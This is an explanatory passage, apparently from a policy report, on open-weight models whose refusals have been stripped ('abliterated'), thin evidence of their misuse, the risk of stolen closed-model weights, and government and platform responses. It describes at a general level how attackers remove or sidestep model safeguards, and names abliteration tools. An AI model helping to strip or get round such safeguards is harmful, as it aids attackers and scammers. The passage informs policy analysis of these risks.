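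Security researchers use stripped models to study attacks, and law enforcement agencies may use them to simulate terrorist plots, as experts told WXXI News. These legitimate uses are a reason to be careful about restricting open models, but they don't weaken the claim that an attacker can use the same models to avoid a closed model's safeguards.

### How much harm have stripped models caused?

There is little public evidence that stripped models have caused serious harm. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. The cases in NPR's May 2026 report are anecdotes. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended an abliteration tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls.

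Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. That total covers at least 11 AI tools of all kinds, so it can't show how much stripped models contributed. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that stripped models are harmless. After an attack, a provider can search its records of how its model was used, but a developer has no such records for a private copy. Investigators learn that an attacker used one only if they seize the computer or the attacker talks. The models that could finish a simulated network attack also date from 2026, and police cases take months or years to become public.

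Stripped models give attackers an easy way around closed models' safeguards, but so far nobody has shown that many attackers use it or that it has made serious attacks much more common. Much of the concern is about what future open models will be able to do.

### Stolen weights

Theft could remove the gap between open and closed models. A thief with a copy of a closed model would have the developer's latest abilities without the developer's filters, and could strip the refusals as with any open model. If the thief took an unreleased model, the stolen copy would be more capable than anything the public could use.

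The public knows little about how well developers guard their weights. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that level three is enough to keep out criminal groups without state backing, but not to reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

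The ratings came from two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Both companies say they are working on the problem. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Stricter access rules also slow research, which is a disadvantage for companies competing with each other.

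A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so ordinary criminals would gain nothing at first. But the safeguards would no longer restrain that government, which could afford the computers to run the model. If someone then published the weights, anyone could download them.

### What governments and platforms have done

Governments have mostly relied on voluntary measures. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that the code also covers open models and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can't monitor these models afterward.

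In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models. On 2 June, an executive order required US agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 in July by arguing that the United States could not risk slowing its developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

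China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The Indian Express reports that in the autumn of 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities.

Other proposals focus on release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to widen access to a model only as they show that it is safe. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try stripping the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Licences that forbid misuse are a weaker option because they are hard to enforce once people have the weights.

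Hosting platforms can restrict access to models trained for harmful purposes. That would make stripped models harder for casual users to find, but people could still share them elsewhere. The developer of one popular abliteration tool told NPR that he was already working to keep it available if platforms began removing such models.

Timing also limits what governments can do. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every user, but no such order could disable the copies of Kimi K3 that people had downloaded.
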